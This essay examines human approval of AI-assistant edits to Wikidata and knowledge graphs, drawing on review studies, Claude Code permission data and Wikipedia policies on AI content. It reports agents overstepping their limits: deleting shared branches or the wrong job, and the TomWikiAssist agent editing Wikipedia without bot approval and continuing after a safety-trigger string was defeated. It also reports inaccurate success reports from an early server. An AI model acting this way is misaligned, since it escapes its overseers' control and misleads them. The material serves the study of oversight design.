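*srj-wikidata-mcp*, the server listed by Glama, lets an assistant read Wikidata freely, but to change anything, even a single statement, the assistant must first draft a plan of at most 30 operations. The server checks the plan, displays it and carries it out only after an explicit confirmation. It refuses new statements that have no source, and it labels every edit in Wikidata's history as prepared by an assistant and approved by a human. Pending plans disappear when the server restarts, so nobody can apply an old plan to an entry that has since changed.

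An early version of the server reported success whenever a request raised no error, even if Wikidata had rejected the edit. The current version checks Wikidata's response for confirmation and reports the result of each operation separately.

The design's list of operations includes removing a statement but not adding a qualifier to an existing one. To record the end of Ana's term, an assistant might have to remove her statement and add it again with an end date, and the reviewer would see an alarming deletion in a harmless edit. The label "human-approved" shows that somebody confirmed the plan but not how carefully they read it. If a similar tool lets the model pass on the confirmation as part of a command, the model could do so without asking the user. A button that only the user can press prevents this.

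OpenRefine, a free program for working with tables of data, offered previews of Wikidata edits before chat assistants did. The user links the table's columns to Wikidata's properties, then checks the resulting edits in a "Preview" tab and any warnings in an "Issues" tab. The user may upload the whole batch despite the warnings. According to OpenRefine's *Overview of Wikibase support*, the program does not warn about conflicts with existing Wikidata content. If the table gives a different birth date from the stored one, the upload adds it as a second statement. The user can undo the whole batch afterwards with a separate tool, EditGroups.

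### Each edit, each batch, risky edits or published edits

Approving every edit separately gives the reviewer the smallest diffs but the most prompts. It can also split changes that belong together. For example, if one edit ends Ana's term as lab director and another starts Marta's, a reviewer who accepts the first and rejects the second leaves the lab with no director on record.

A batch keeps related changes together and lets a reviewer approve or reject them in one decision, but people read long lists less carefully. As a compromise, *srj-wikidata-mcp* limits a batch to 30 operations.

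Other systems require approval only for risky actions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform where coding agents help run scientific workflows, an agent can by default read anything and edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without approval. It needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or to submit a workflow. One reason is that an agent that could freely edit its own settings could change which actions need approval.

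Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division for its coding agent. Reading needs no approval, and neither do edits within the project, because the user can review them through version control. A second model decides whether to approve most other actions.

A knowledge graph could accept additions automatically and require human approval for deletions, mergers of two entities, changes to the schema and edits that touch many triples. But a small edit can still be a bad one. Replacing Ana's name with Marta's in the 2019 term changes only one triple, so a rule based on size would allow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A rule that always allows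 new entries, for instance, would also let the model create a second entry for Marta.

With review after publication, the edit takes effect at once and somebody checks it later. This is the fastest method, and it suits a store with a full edit history and many attentive readers. But until somebody notices a mistake, everyone who looks up the affected entry gets the wrong answer, and a small institute may have nobody who regularly reads the list of recent changes.

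Selective review saves time only if the system selects the right edits for people to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

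### The argument for mandatory approval

The case for having a person approve every edit can be set out as follows:

1. Models still make wrong edits.
2. Automatic checks miss some of them.
3. Reviewers catch enough of the rest.
4. An error that gets through costs more than the review.
5. Therefore, a person should approve every edit.

The first premise is true at present, but it is arguably becoming less true each month. The tests of shared names by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues only partly support this objection. The newest models stopped guessing when the search tool showed both matches, but kept guessing when it hid one. The error rate therefore depends on the tools as much as on the model, so an institute should measure its own error rate before deciding how much to review.

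The evidence for the second premise is edits like the one that made Paulo Nunes director instead of Marta Sousa and still passed every check. One objection is that a second model can check an edit's content as well as its form. Anthropic's automatic reviewer does something similar for commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

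In Anthropic's test, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the company's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, such as "clean up", as permission. A model could make the same mistake with "take Ana out", which might mean ending her term or deleting it.

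A second model therefore leaves fewer errors for people to find, but the third premise is still needed. That premise may also become harder to satisfy, because the errors the second model misses are probably the ones that look most like permitted edits.

The third premise has another problem when people edit by conversation, because the reviewer is usually the person who asked for the edit. This person can notice that the model chose the wrong Ana, but probably won't notice that they had the wrong lab in mind when they made the request. Only a second person, or a source that contradicts the request, is likely to catch that mistake.

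### Approving out of habit

Claude Code users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in an earlier account and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were sound, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. They may examine plans more closely because plans are written in terms they can judge, although they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

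In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length.

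The third premise depends on how many of the automatic reviewer's misses the testers would have caught. The reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of them, about 5%. Adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and used this result to justify making automatic review the default. The testers also worked on code that was not their own, so they had little to lose. A librarian who has maintained a catalogue for ten years would probably look more closely at a command to delete part of it, but would probably be less careful after fifty prompts in one afternoon.

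Reports from ordinary users suggest the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision.

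Experienced users let Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That can work for a programming task that lasts an hour, but an edit to a graph takes less than a second, which is too fast for a user to interrupt.

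### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers do better when the screen shows them the information they need. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or rejected actions proposed by an agent. In one example, the user allows only summary totals to go to an auditor. The agent asks to send a file called report.csv, which it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name doesn't indicate the source, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

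Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
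| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 volunteers per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Volunteers also rejected more safe requests with each improvement. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

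The volunteers with the most basic screen caught 45%, over three times the share in Anthropic's experiment. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were only reviewing, and half of what they saw was unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were doing other work and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Everyday editing is much more like what Anthropic's testers were doing, so the percentages in the table are probably too high for it.

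People also find it hard to tell when they have reviewed something badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily identified the fault when it caused a visible failure. When nothing failed, they often ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, missed it, and remained confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new review screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

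Most wrong edits to a graph are silent in this sense. The entry for the Lisbon lab looks normal after the model has recorded the wrong director. A harness can make some of these errors visible by adding a warning to the diff, such as "this edit removes a statement that has a source" or "this person has never worked at this lab". The last row of the example screen would similarly flag edits that cannot be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends including this information in permission prompts so that users can save their attention for actions they cannot reverse.

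### Experts and helpful displays

The most relevant study of over-trust is *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025), though its participants asked questions of a knowledge graph and did not edit it. The researchers built LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn a question into a graph query, and designed its displays to help users spot mistakes. One display shows the query's path through the graph, another lists the entities and properties with their descriptions, and a third shows the system's current step.

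Fourteen practitioners tried LinkQ on Wikidata and a cybersecurity graph. All had worked with knowledge graphs and language models, and eight rated themselves graph experts. The researchers warned them that LinkQ would make mistakes and included questions that it tended to get wrong.

Participants often trusted the wrong answers anyway. Four accepted answers without trying to check them. Others noticed something odd but found a reason to dismiss it. When LinkQ named *Gladiator* as the best picture of 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but supposed its recent sequel might have won. When LinkQ wrongly found no vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another participant reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

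Expertise changed what participants looked at more than it protected them from mistakes. Those with little experience of graphs almost never read a query before running it. The experts studied the queries carefully, but tended to believe the result if the query's structure matched what they expected. One was certain of the answer before the query had run. An expert who reviews Marta's appointment could make the same mistake, because the new term has the structure an appointment should have. The problem may be that Ana's term is still open, which Marta's entry doesn't show.

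Li and colleagues suspect that participants over-trusted LinkQ mainly because of the display of its progress, which participants liked best. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without the displays, so the researchers could not measure how much over-trust the displays caused.

Some participants did check effectively. Seven followed links to the underlying entries, and five looked up related facts that ought to agree with the answer. One wanted to see every "Poseidon" the model could have chosen from. The row for Ana Lopes on the example screen is based on that idea.

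### People and models checking the same facts

Two papers on the Computer Science Knowledge Graph compare human reviewers with models. The graph, which a program built from 6.7 million scientific articles, contains statements such as "support vector machine – outperforms – decision tree". Two older automatic checks already removed many bad statements. In *Enhancing Scientific Knowledge Graph Generation Pipelines with LLMs and Human-in-the-Loop*, Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues added GPT-4o as a further check and raised precision from 75% to 87%. In *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025) confirmed the gain and tested nine ways of combining models and people.

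GPT-4o also rejected many correct statements. Recall fell from 79% to 62%, and F1 from 77% to 72%. F1 rose to 82% when a person decided only the cases in which a language model disagreed with the older checks. People judged 12% of the 3,600 statements in the test.

The human reviewer in that test was simulated, however. Three senior researchers had earlier judged every statement, and their majority vote defined the right answer. The simulated reviewer's answer was one of those same three judgments, picked at random, so it was bound to match the majority most of the time.

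The researchers then repeated the test on 600 of the statements with four doctoral researchers who had not been involved before:

| Who decides | Precision | Recall | F1 | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older checks alone | 73% | 77% | 75% | 0 |
| People review everything that the older checks accept | 81% | 42% | 56% | 300 |
| GPT-4o reviews everything that the older checks accept | 85% | 59% | 70% | 0 |
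| People decide when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the older checks disagree | 75% | 83% | 79% | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdict stands when they disagree | 74% | 85% | 79% | 0 |

Adding people no longer improved the results. When people settled disagreements, the F1 score was no better than when the model settled them, and full human review gave the worst score in the table.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewers caught. The older checks accepted 300 statements, of which 219 (73%) were correct and 81 were wrong. Those 219 were 77% of all the correct statements in the sample, which therefore contained about 284. After human review, about 119 correct statements (42% of the 284) and 28 wrong ones remained. The reviewers therefore removed roughly 53 of the 81 wrong statements (65%) and 100 of the 219 correct ones (45%). By the same calculation, GPT-4o removed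 about 63% of the wrong statements and only 23% of the correct ones.

Tsaneva and colleagues suggest that the new reviewers' junior status may explain part of the result. The answer key is also disputable, because many scientific claims of this kind are true in one setting and false in another. Judging whether one method outperforms another is also harder than checking whether an edit matches a request. But when an edit adds new facts, someone has to judge them, and in this test a model from 2024 judged claims at least as well as four people with doctoral training in the subject.

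### Finding the other page

Reviewers may do better if software finds the evidence for them. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for passages that contradict a given statement and shows them to the user with an explanation. For example, one article gave the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the birth date in his own article made him 34. The contradiction is obvious when both passages are shown together, but someone reading the first would be unlikely to look for the second.

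Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several of them.

CLAIRE also raised many false alarms. In a random sample of 700 facts from Wikipedia, it flagged 44, of which the researchers confirmed 23. One editor was annoyed each time the tool was wrong. Reviewers could soon learn to ignore a warning on an approval screen if it is wrong about half the time.

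The editors were looking for errors, which is different from approving edits during other work. Even so, the same kind of search could run on a proposed edit before anyone sees it. For Marta's appointment, it could find a page that still names Ana as director, or an announcement that confirms the change.

### When review pays

The fourth premise compares the cost of an error with the cost of a review. Let p be the chance that an edit is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong edit, L the loss that catching it prevents, and c the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus c for the review itself. Review is therefore worth its cost when

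p × d × L > c

Suppose a user asks the model to add a laboratory's web address. The figures here and in the next example are invented. The model gets 2% of such additions wrong, the reviewer catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error wastes 15 minutes of somebody's time. Review takes half a minute, in line with the times that Hossain and colleagues measured. Each review saves an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × 15, or 0.15 minutes, which is nine seconds, but takes 30 seconds. Over a thousand additions, the institute would spend more than eight hours on review to prevent ten errors that would have wasted two and a half hours in total.

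Reviewers also reject good edits, and the simple rule leaves this out. If f is the share of correct edits that they reject and g the cost of each wrong rejection, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × g

With f at 10% and g at two minutes, wrong rejections cost about 12 seconds per addition. That alone is more than review saves.

A bulk deletion is different because a mistake can take many hours to repair. Suppose a user types "Remove everyone who has left the institute", and the model drafts a command that deletes 400 entries. Some of these people once directed laboratories, and deleting their entries would leave gaps in the laboratories' histories. Assume a 10% chance of a serious mistake that would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to repair. A careful reviewer who spends five seconds on each entry needs about 33 minutes and has a 60% chance of noticing the problem. The expected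 saving is 0.1 × 0.6 × 2,400, or 144 minutes, over four times the time spent on review.

A half-minute glance would also satisfy the rule. Even with only a 5% chance of catching the mistake, it would save 12 minutes on average, or 11.5 after subtracting the time it takes. The careful review would leave the institute 111 minutes better off, so the institute should choose that one. The rule only shows whether a review is better than none. To choose between two kinds of review, the institute has to compare p × d × L − c for each.

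The best objection to the fourth premise is that undoing an error often takes less time than preventing it. If the institute can restore the 400 entries with one click and somebody notices the mistake the next day, the loss might be only an hour. Careful review would then take 33 minutes and save 3.6. But this depends on somebody noticing, and people seldom notice a missing entry. If half of such mistakes stayed hidden until the old copies had expired, the average loss would be 1,230 minutes, and careful review would again be worthwhile.

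Anthropic lists serious mistakes of this kind from its own staff's use of coding agents. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. Another tried to run changes on a live database. A third, told "cancel my job", searched the queue, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, much as a model might pick the wrong Ana. Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer did far better than the testers, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

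The four premises therefore support human approval for some edits, but not for every edit. They also count against approving every edit, because each unnecessary prompt uses up attention. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. If unnecessary prompts about web addresses caused the same decline in the person who glances at bulk deletions, the expected saving per deletion would fall from about 41 minutes to 12.

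The person who clicks "accept" also has different incentives from the institute. They spend the half-minute on the review, while a mistake mostly harms people who consult the graph later. A user can therefore have good reason to accept an edit without checking it, even when the check would be worthwhile for the institute as a whole. For deletions and other changes that are hard to reverse, the institute should give the decision to someone who is responsible for the graph and did not ask for the edit.

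## How Wikipedia and Wikidata govern machine edits

On most pages of Wikipedia and Wikidata, an edit takes effect immediately and other volunteers check it afterwards. Both sites therefore need rules for which machine edits to accept. Each site makes its own, as does each language edition of Wikipedia.

English Wikipedia first considered something close to an approval step. Wikipedia's failed proposal for a large language model policy would have allowed a model's text if the editor checked it by hand, including its references, and disclosed which model had produced it. The proposal never won enough support, and editors have since adopted stricter rules:

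| Date | Rule on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Administrators may quickly delete AI-generated pages that nobody has reviewed, if the pages meet set criteria |
| 24 November 2025 | Editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch |
| 20 March 2026 | Editors may not use language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions |
| By June 2026 | Editors may remove a series of suspected AI contributions without checking each one |

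404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported the first of these changes, and Willison (2025) gives the date of the second. The November rule was only two sentences long and did not cover text that a model added to an existing article. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded the rule as a placeholder.

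Editors accepted the March rule by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. A later wording, quoted by Information Age, allows only "basic copyedits". The guideline also makes an exception for translating articles from other language editions, which has its own guidance.

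According to the guideline, even a copyedit can change a text's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it. Suppose an editor writes, "Marta Sousa has directed the lab since March 2026," and a model changes this to "Marta Sousa was appointed director in March 2026." The new sentence reads well, but the institute may have appointed her in January to start in March. A reviewer checking only the style would see the new wording in the diff and probably accept it.

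The guideline does not address an assistant that replaces one name in an article at a user's request. Such an assistant generates almost no text, so the reasons for the ban apply only weakly. A user who dictates the new sentence and checks the source does most of what the failed proposal would have required.

German-language Wikipedia adopted a broader ban than English Wikipedia's, with the support of almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. In May 2026, Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a guideline similar to the English one. Editors there may use a model to proofread their own text, to find sources, or to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

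### Why a promise to check was not enough

The main argument for the ban is that language models shift work from the people who add text to the volunteers who check it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. With a model, someone can add a page of text in a minute, but a volunteer checking it still has to open every source. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors.

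Checking is also hard because a cited source often exists but does not support the claim. Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, ran new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. Its review of 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, reported that Pangram had flagged 178 of 3,078 articles. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained claims that their cited sources did not support. Invented sources were much rarer, so a reviewer who only confirmed that each source existed would have missed most of the problem.

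Newer models still seem to have this problem. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 panel at which Sage Ross, Wiki Education's technology chief, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history, said he had found a failure of this kind in every flagged text he examined. Both reports come from people who looked closely at suspicious work, and neither gives an error rate for models in general.

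Statements in a knowledge graph can also cite sources that don't support them. If a model adds "Lisbon lab – director – Marta Sousa" and cites the institute's annual report, the diff shows the statement and its source, but the reviewer has to open the report to find out whether it mentions her.

### Judging an edit by its style

Ross explained that Wikipedia's editors used to decide how far to trust someone new partly by the quality of the newcomer's writing, because coherent text showed some familiarity with the subject. Models now produce such text for anyone, including people who want to promote a product in a suitably neutral tone.

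Editors have learned to recognise some signs of AI writing, but they make mistakes. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, a Wikipedia advice page, cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly judged whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. Even that accuracy would produce many false accusations if AI-generated articles were uncommon. Suppose a model wrote 50 of 1,000 articles, and a reviewer judges 90% of each kind correctly. The reviewer would flag 45 of the AI-generated articles and 95 of the 950 that people wrote, so about two-thirds of the flagged articles would be human-written.

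Pangram appears to do better. When Wiki Education tested it on years of student work, it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The test showed a low false-alarm rate on older student writing but did not measure how much AI-generated text Pangram misses. Instructors still treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student. In some cases, the flagged text was already in the Wikipedia article before the student edited it.

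For these reasons, the March guideline requires editors to have more than stylistic signs before they impose sanctions. They should also consider the person's other recent edits and whether the text complies with the content policies.

Style helps reviewers even less on Wikidata, because a triple that names Marta Sousa as director looks the same whether a person typed it, a script copied it from a spreadsheet or a language model inferred it from a conversation. Reviewers have to judge the triple by its source, the account that added it and that account's other edits.

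### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, two weeks before the stricter guideline, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia. It created several articles about AI safety and forecasting, including one on Long Bets. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest description of what followed.

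When editors raised the problem, the account replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude and on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without a person directing each step. It then added a notice to its user page that included the words "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing".

One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account for unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. The agent acknowledged on its blog that it had not applied for approval.

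Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked on the agent's talk page what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. An editor tried the character string again, but this time the agent kept running and posted a complaint about that editor's conduct. Wikipedia then withdrew the agent's access to the talk page. Public code records suggested that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts.

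The character string failed because it depended on software that the operator controlled. The block worked because Wikipedia enforced it on its own servers, whatever model or harness the operator used. For the same reason, an institute should limit an assistant's write access in the graph store itself. An instruction in the prompt, or a setting in a harness that users can alter, gives much weaker protection.

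The agent's disclosure told editors what they were dealing with and helped them find its other edits, but its statement about responsibility wasn't useful. Wikipedia's community can ask a human editor to repair a series of mistakes and can ban someone who refuses. An agent can also promise to repair its mistakes, but it may not remember the edits a week later, and nobody else had clearly agreed to answer for them. The operator's name was also of doubtful value, because the agent could have made it up and Wikipedia's privacy rules restrict what editors may do with such information.

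The case also showed that editors were unsure what counts as a bot. Some thought the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others replied that the older concern was speed and volume, but an agent can edit at a person's pace. The Wikipedian quotes an editor who saw no practical difference between an agent and a human pretending to be one. If so, rules about the quality and sources of an edit are easier to enforce than rules about whether a person or an agent made it.

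On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The account changed a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which hide the origin of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. These two cases don't show how many other accounts have gone unnoticed.

### Removing edits without checking them

A block stops new edits but leaves the old ones in place. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo a series of them without checking each one. Three conditions apply:

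1. The editor is blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has disclosed the AI use and agreed to the clean-up. Failing these, a public discussion must have approved the removal.
2. If a block is in force, the editor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion is under way.
3. The contributions match, in timing and pattern, edits that were very likely AI-generated.

Volunteers can then revert the person's changes to existing articles and propose deleting any article to which the person was the only significant contributor. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article if nobody has objected.

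Anyone may restore the material, but they must first review all of it and its sources, and they take responsibility for it. This means that editors who want to keep a passage have to check it, rather than those who doubt it.

The obvious objection is that this destroys good work along with bad. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much of the material is sound. Let q be the share of sound passages, g the value of keeping one and c the cost of checking one. Checking everything and keeping what is sound gains q × g − c per passage, while removing everything gains nothing and costs almost nothing. Removal is better when

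c > q × g

If checking a passage takes 15 minutes and writing a sound one again would take 20, checking saves time only when more than 75% of the passages are sound. Fewer than a third of the articles that Pangram flagged for Wiki Education were free of unsupported claims. A single bad sentence could count against a whole article, so the share of sound passages was probably higher, but it may still have been well below 75%.

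The calculation also assumes that nobody restores anything, but someone who knows the subject may be able to check a passage in two minutes, and the guideline encourages them to do so.

A company or institute could use the same method on its own graph, but only if it records which model made each edit and when. If a faulty version of an assistant ran for a week in May, it could reverse that week's edits and restore the ones that people vouch for. Without these records, it would have to check every edit or leave the errors in place.

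### How Wikidata handles bots and batches

It is unclear whether Wikidata has adopted any rule specifically on language models, and English Wikipedia's guidelines do not apply there. Wikidata's main control on machine edits is its bot policy, which predates chat assistants. An operator describes a task, asks the community for permission, and runs the bot from a separate account. Others can inspect a trial run of 50 to 250 edits before the bot begins full operation.

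The community thus approves a process, and individual edits need no approval. On English Wikipedia, a flagged bot's edits even get less scrutiny than a person's, because under the bot policy they do not appear by default in the list of recent changes. This makes sense for a script that copies population figures from an official table, since it handles every town the same way.

A trial run is weaker evidence of a language model's accuracy. If all 250 trial edits are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.012)^250 is about 0.05. At that rate, 100,000 edits would contain 1,200 errors. With a trial of 50 edits, the limit rises to 5.8%. These limits assume that later edits are like those in the trial. Later edits may involve ambiguous names that the trial did not include, and the developer may replace the model with a new version. An institute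 that approves an assistant in this way should repeat the trial whenever the model changes and keep inspecting a random sample of edits.

Wikimedia Deutschland's own MCP server can only read Wikidata, so it raises none of these problems. An assistant that edits Wikidata needs another tool and a user's account. The entry's history attributes the edit to that account, with the time and a summary, but does not automatically show that a model chose the property or the value. *srj-wikidata-mcp* adds a label to show this, but other tools might not, so an assistant's edit can look exactly like one the user made by hand.

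Users can also make large batches of edits from ordinary accounts, with tools such as OpenRefine, so it was already hard to separate bots from people using powerful tools. Assistants make it harder. A user who asks for one change and reads the diff is close to an ordinary editor, but one who types "add the directors of every laboratory in Portugal" and confirms the edits without checking them is effectively running an unapproved bot.

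Anyone can undo a single edit from an entry's history. Batch-editing tools put a shared identifier in their edit summaries, and EditGroups uses it to group the edits and undo them together. Undoing an edit is harder once other people have built on it. If a batch created a second entry for Marta Sousa and somebody has since attached her publications to it, undoing the batch will not move them to the right entry.

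### Finding bad edits automatically

Wikidata gets too many edits for volunteers to read them all, so researchers have built programs that flag likely vandalism. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2016) reported that their program scored 0.991 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen case of vandalism as riskier than a randomly chosen good edit. Wikidata's rule-based filter scored 0.865.

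*Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes a classifier that could catch 89% of vandalism while reducing the number of edits that volunteers had to review by 98%. Suppose 400 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. Volunteers would review 2,000 edits instead of all 100,000 and find 356 of the 400. The other 1,644 edits they reviewed, or 82%, would be harmless, and 44 bad edits would stay in the graph.

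The classifier would probably do much worse at finding a model's mistakes. It relied heavily on information about the user, because vandals tend to have new or anonymous accounts. If an assistant works through a respected editor's account, the classifier would score its edits using that editor's information. The assistant's mistakes are also plausible, unlike much vandalism. If it gives the wrong Ana an end date, for example, neither the account nor the date looks suspicious.

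A later system, described in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) by Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues, relies more on content. It turns each change to Wikidata into text and has a multilingual language model assess it. They report that it outperformed the system Wikidata was using. But like the earlier system, it looks for vandalism, and a false but plausible appointment might read just like a true one.

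### Before or after publication

Review before publication can drive people away. In *Accept, Decline, Postpone*, Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014) studied Articles for Creation, an English Wikipedia process in which newcomers write drafts and reviewers check them against minimum standards before publication. The process was meant to help newcomers succeed, but the researchers found that it made them less productive.

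The study concerned human writers, and its main lesson does not carry over to a model, because an agent does not lose interest in contributing when its draft waits for three weeks. The person using the agent might lose interest, especially if they asked for a small correction they could have made by hand in a minute. Long waits are therefore still a drawback when people edit through conversation, but they do not justify letting an autonomous agent publish freely.

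The stronger argument against reviewing agents' edits before publication is that there may not be enough reviewers. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person. If one agent makes an edit every ten minutes and each edit takes five minutes to check, each day's edits take 12 hours to review. The queue grows without limit unless the site restricts how much each agent may submit. Review after publication has the same problem, and the unchecked edits are already public.

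The harm an error does depends on how long it lasts as well as how many people see it. To use invented numbers, an error on a page with 10,000 readers a day misleads about 400 people if somebody corrects it after an hour, while an error on a page with five readers a day misleads about 1,800 if it lasts a year. Prior review may therefore be most useful for obscure entries, where later correction is slowest. Ross also observed that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, and that even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation. A false claim can therefore reach people who never read the page.

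Wikidata's edits are small and it keeps their full history, which makes it practical to review them after publication, but few people watch the entry for a minor laboratory. A private knowledge graph usually has even fewer people watching it, so its owners have more reason than Wikidata to review risky edits before applying them.

In AFP's June 2026 article *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said that models could not be trusted enough to edit directly, but that agents might alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. An agent could report that the Lisbon lab has a new director and link to the announcement, and a person would then make the change. For a single fact, this takes the person little longer than approving a finished edit and requires them to open the source. For 400 facts, it would be far slower, and the person might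 start copying the agent's suggestions without reading the announcements.
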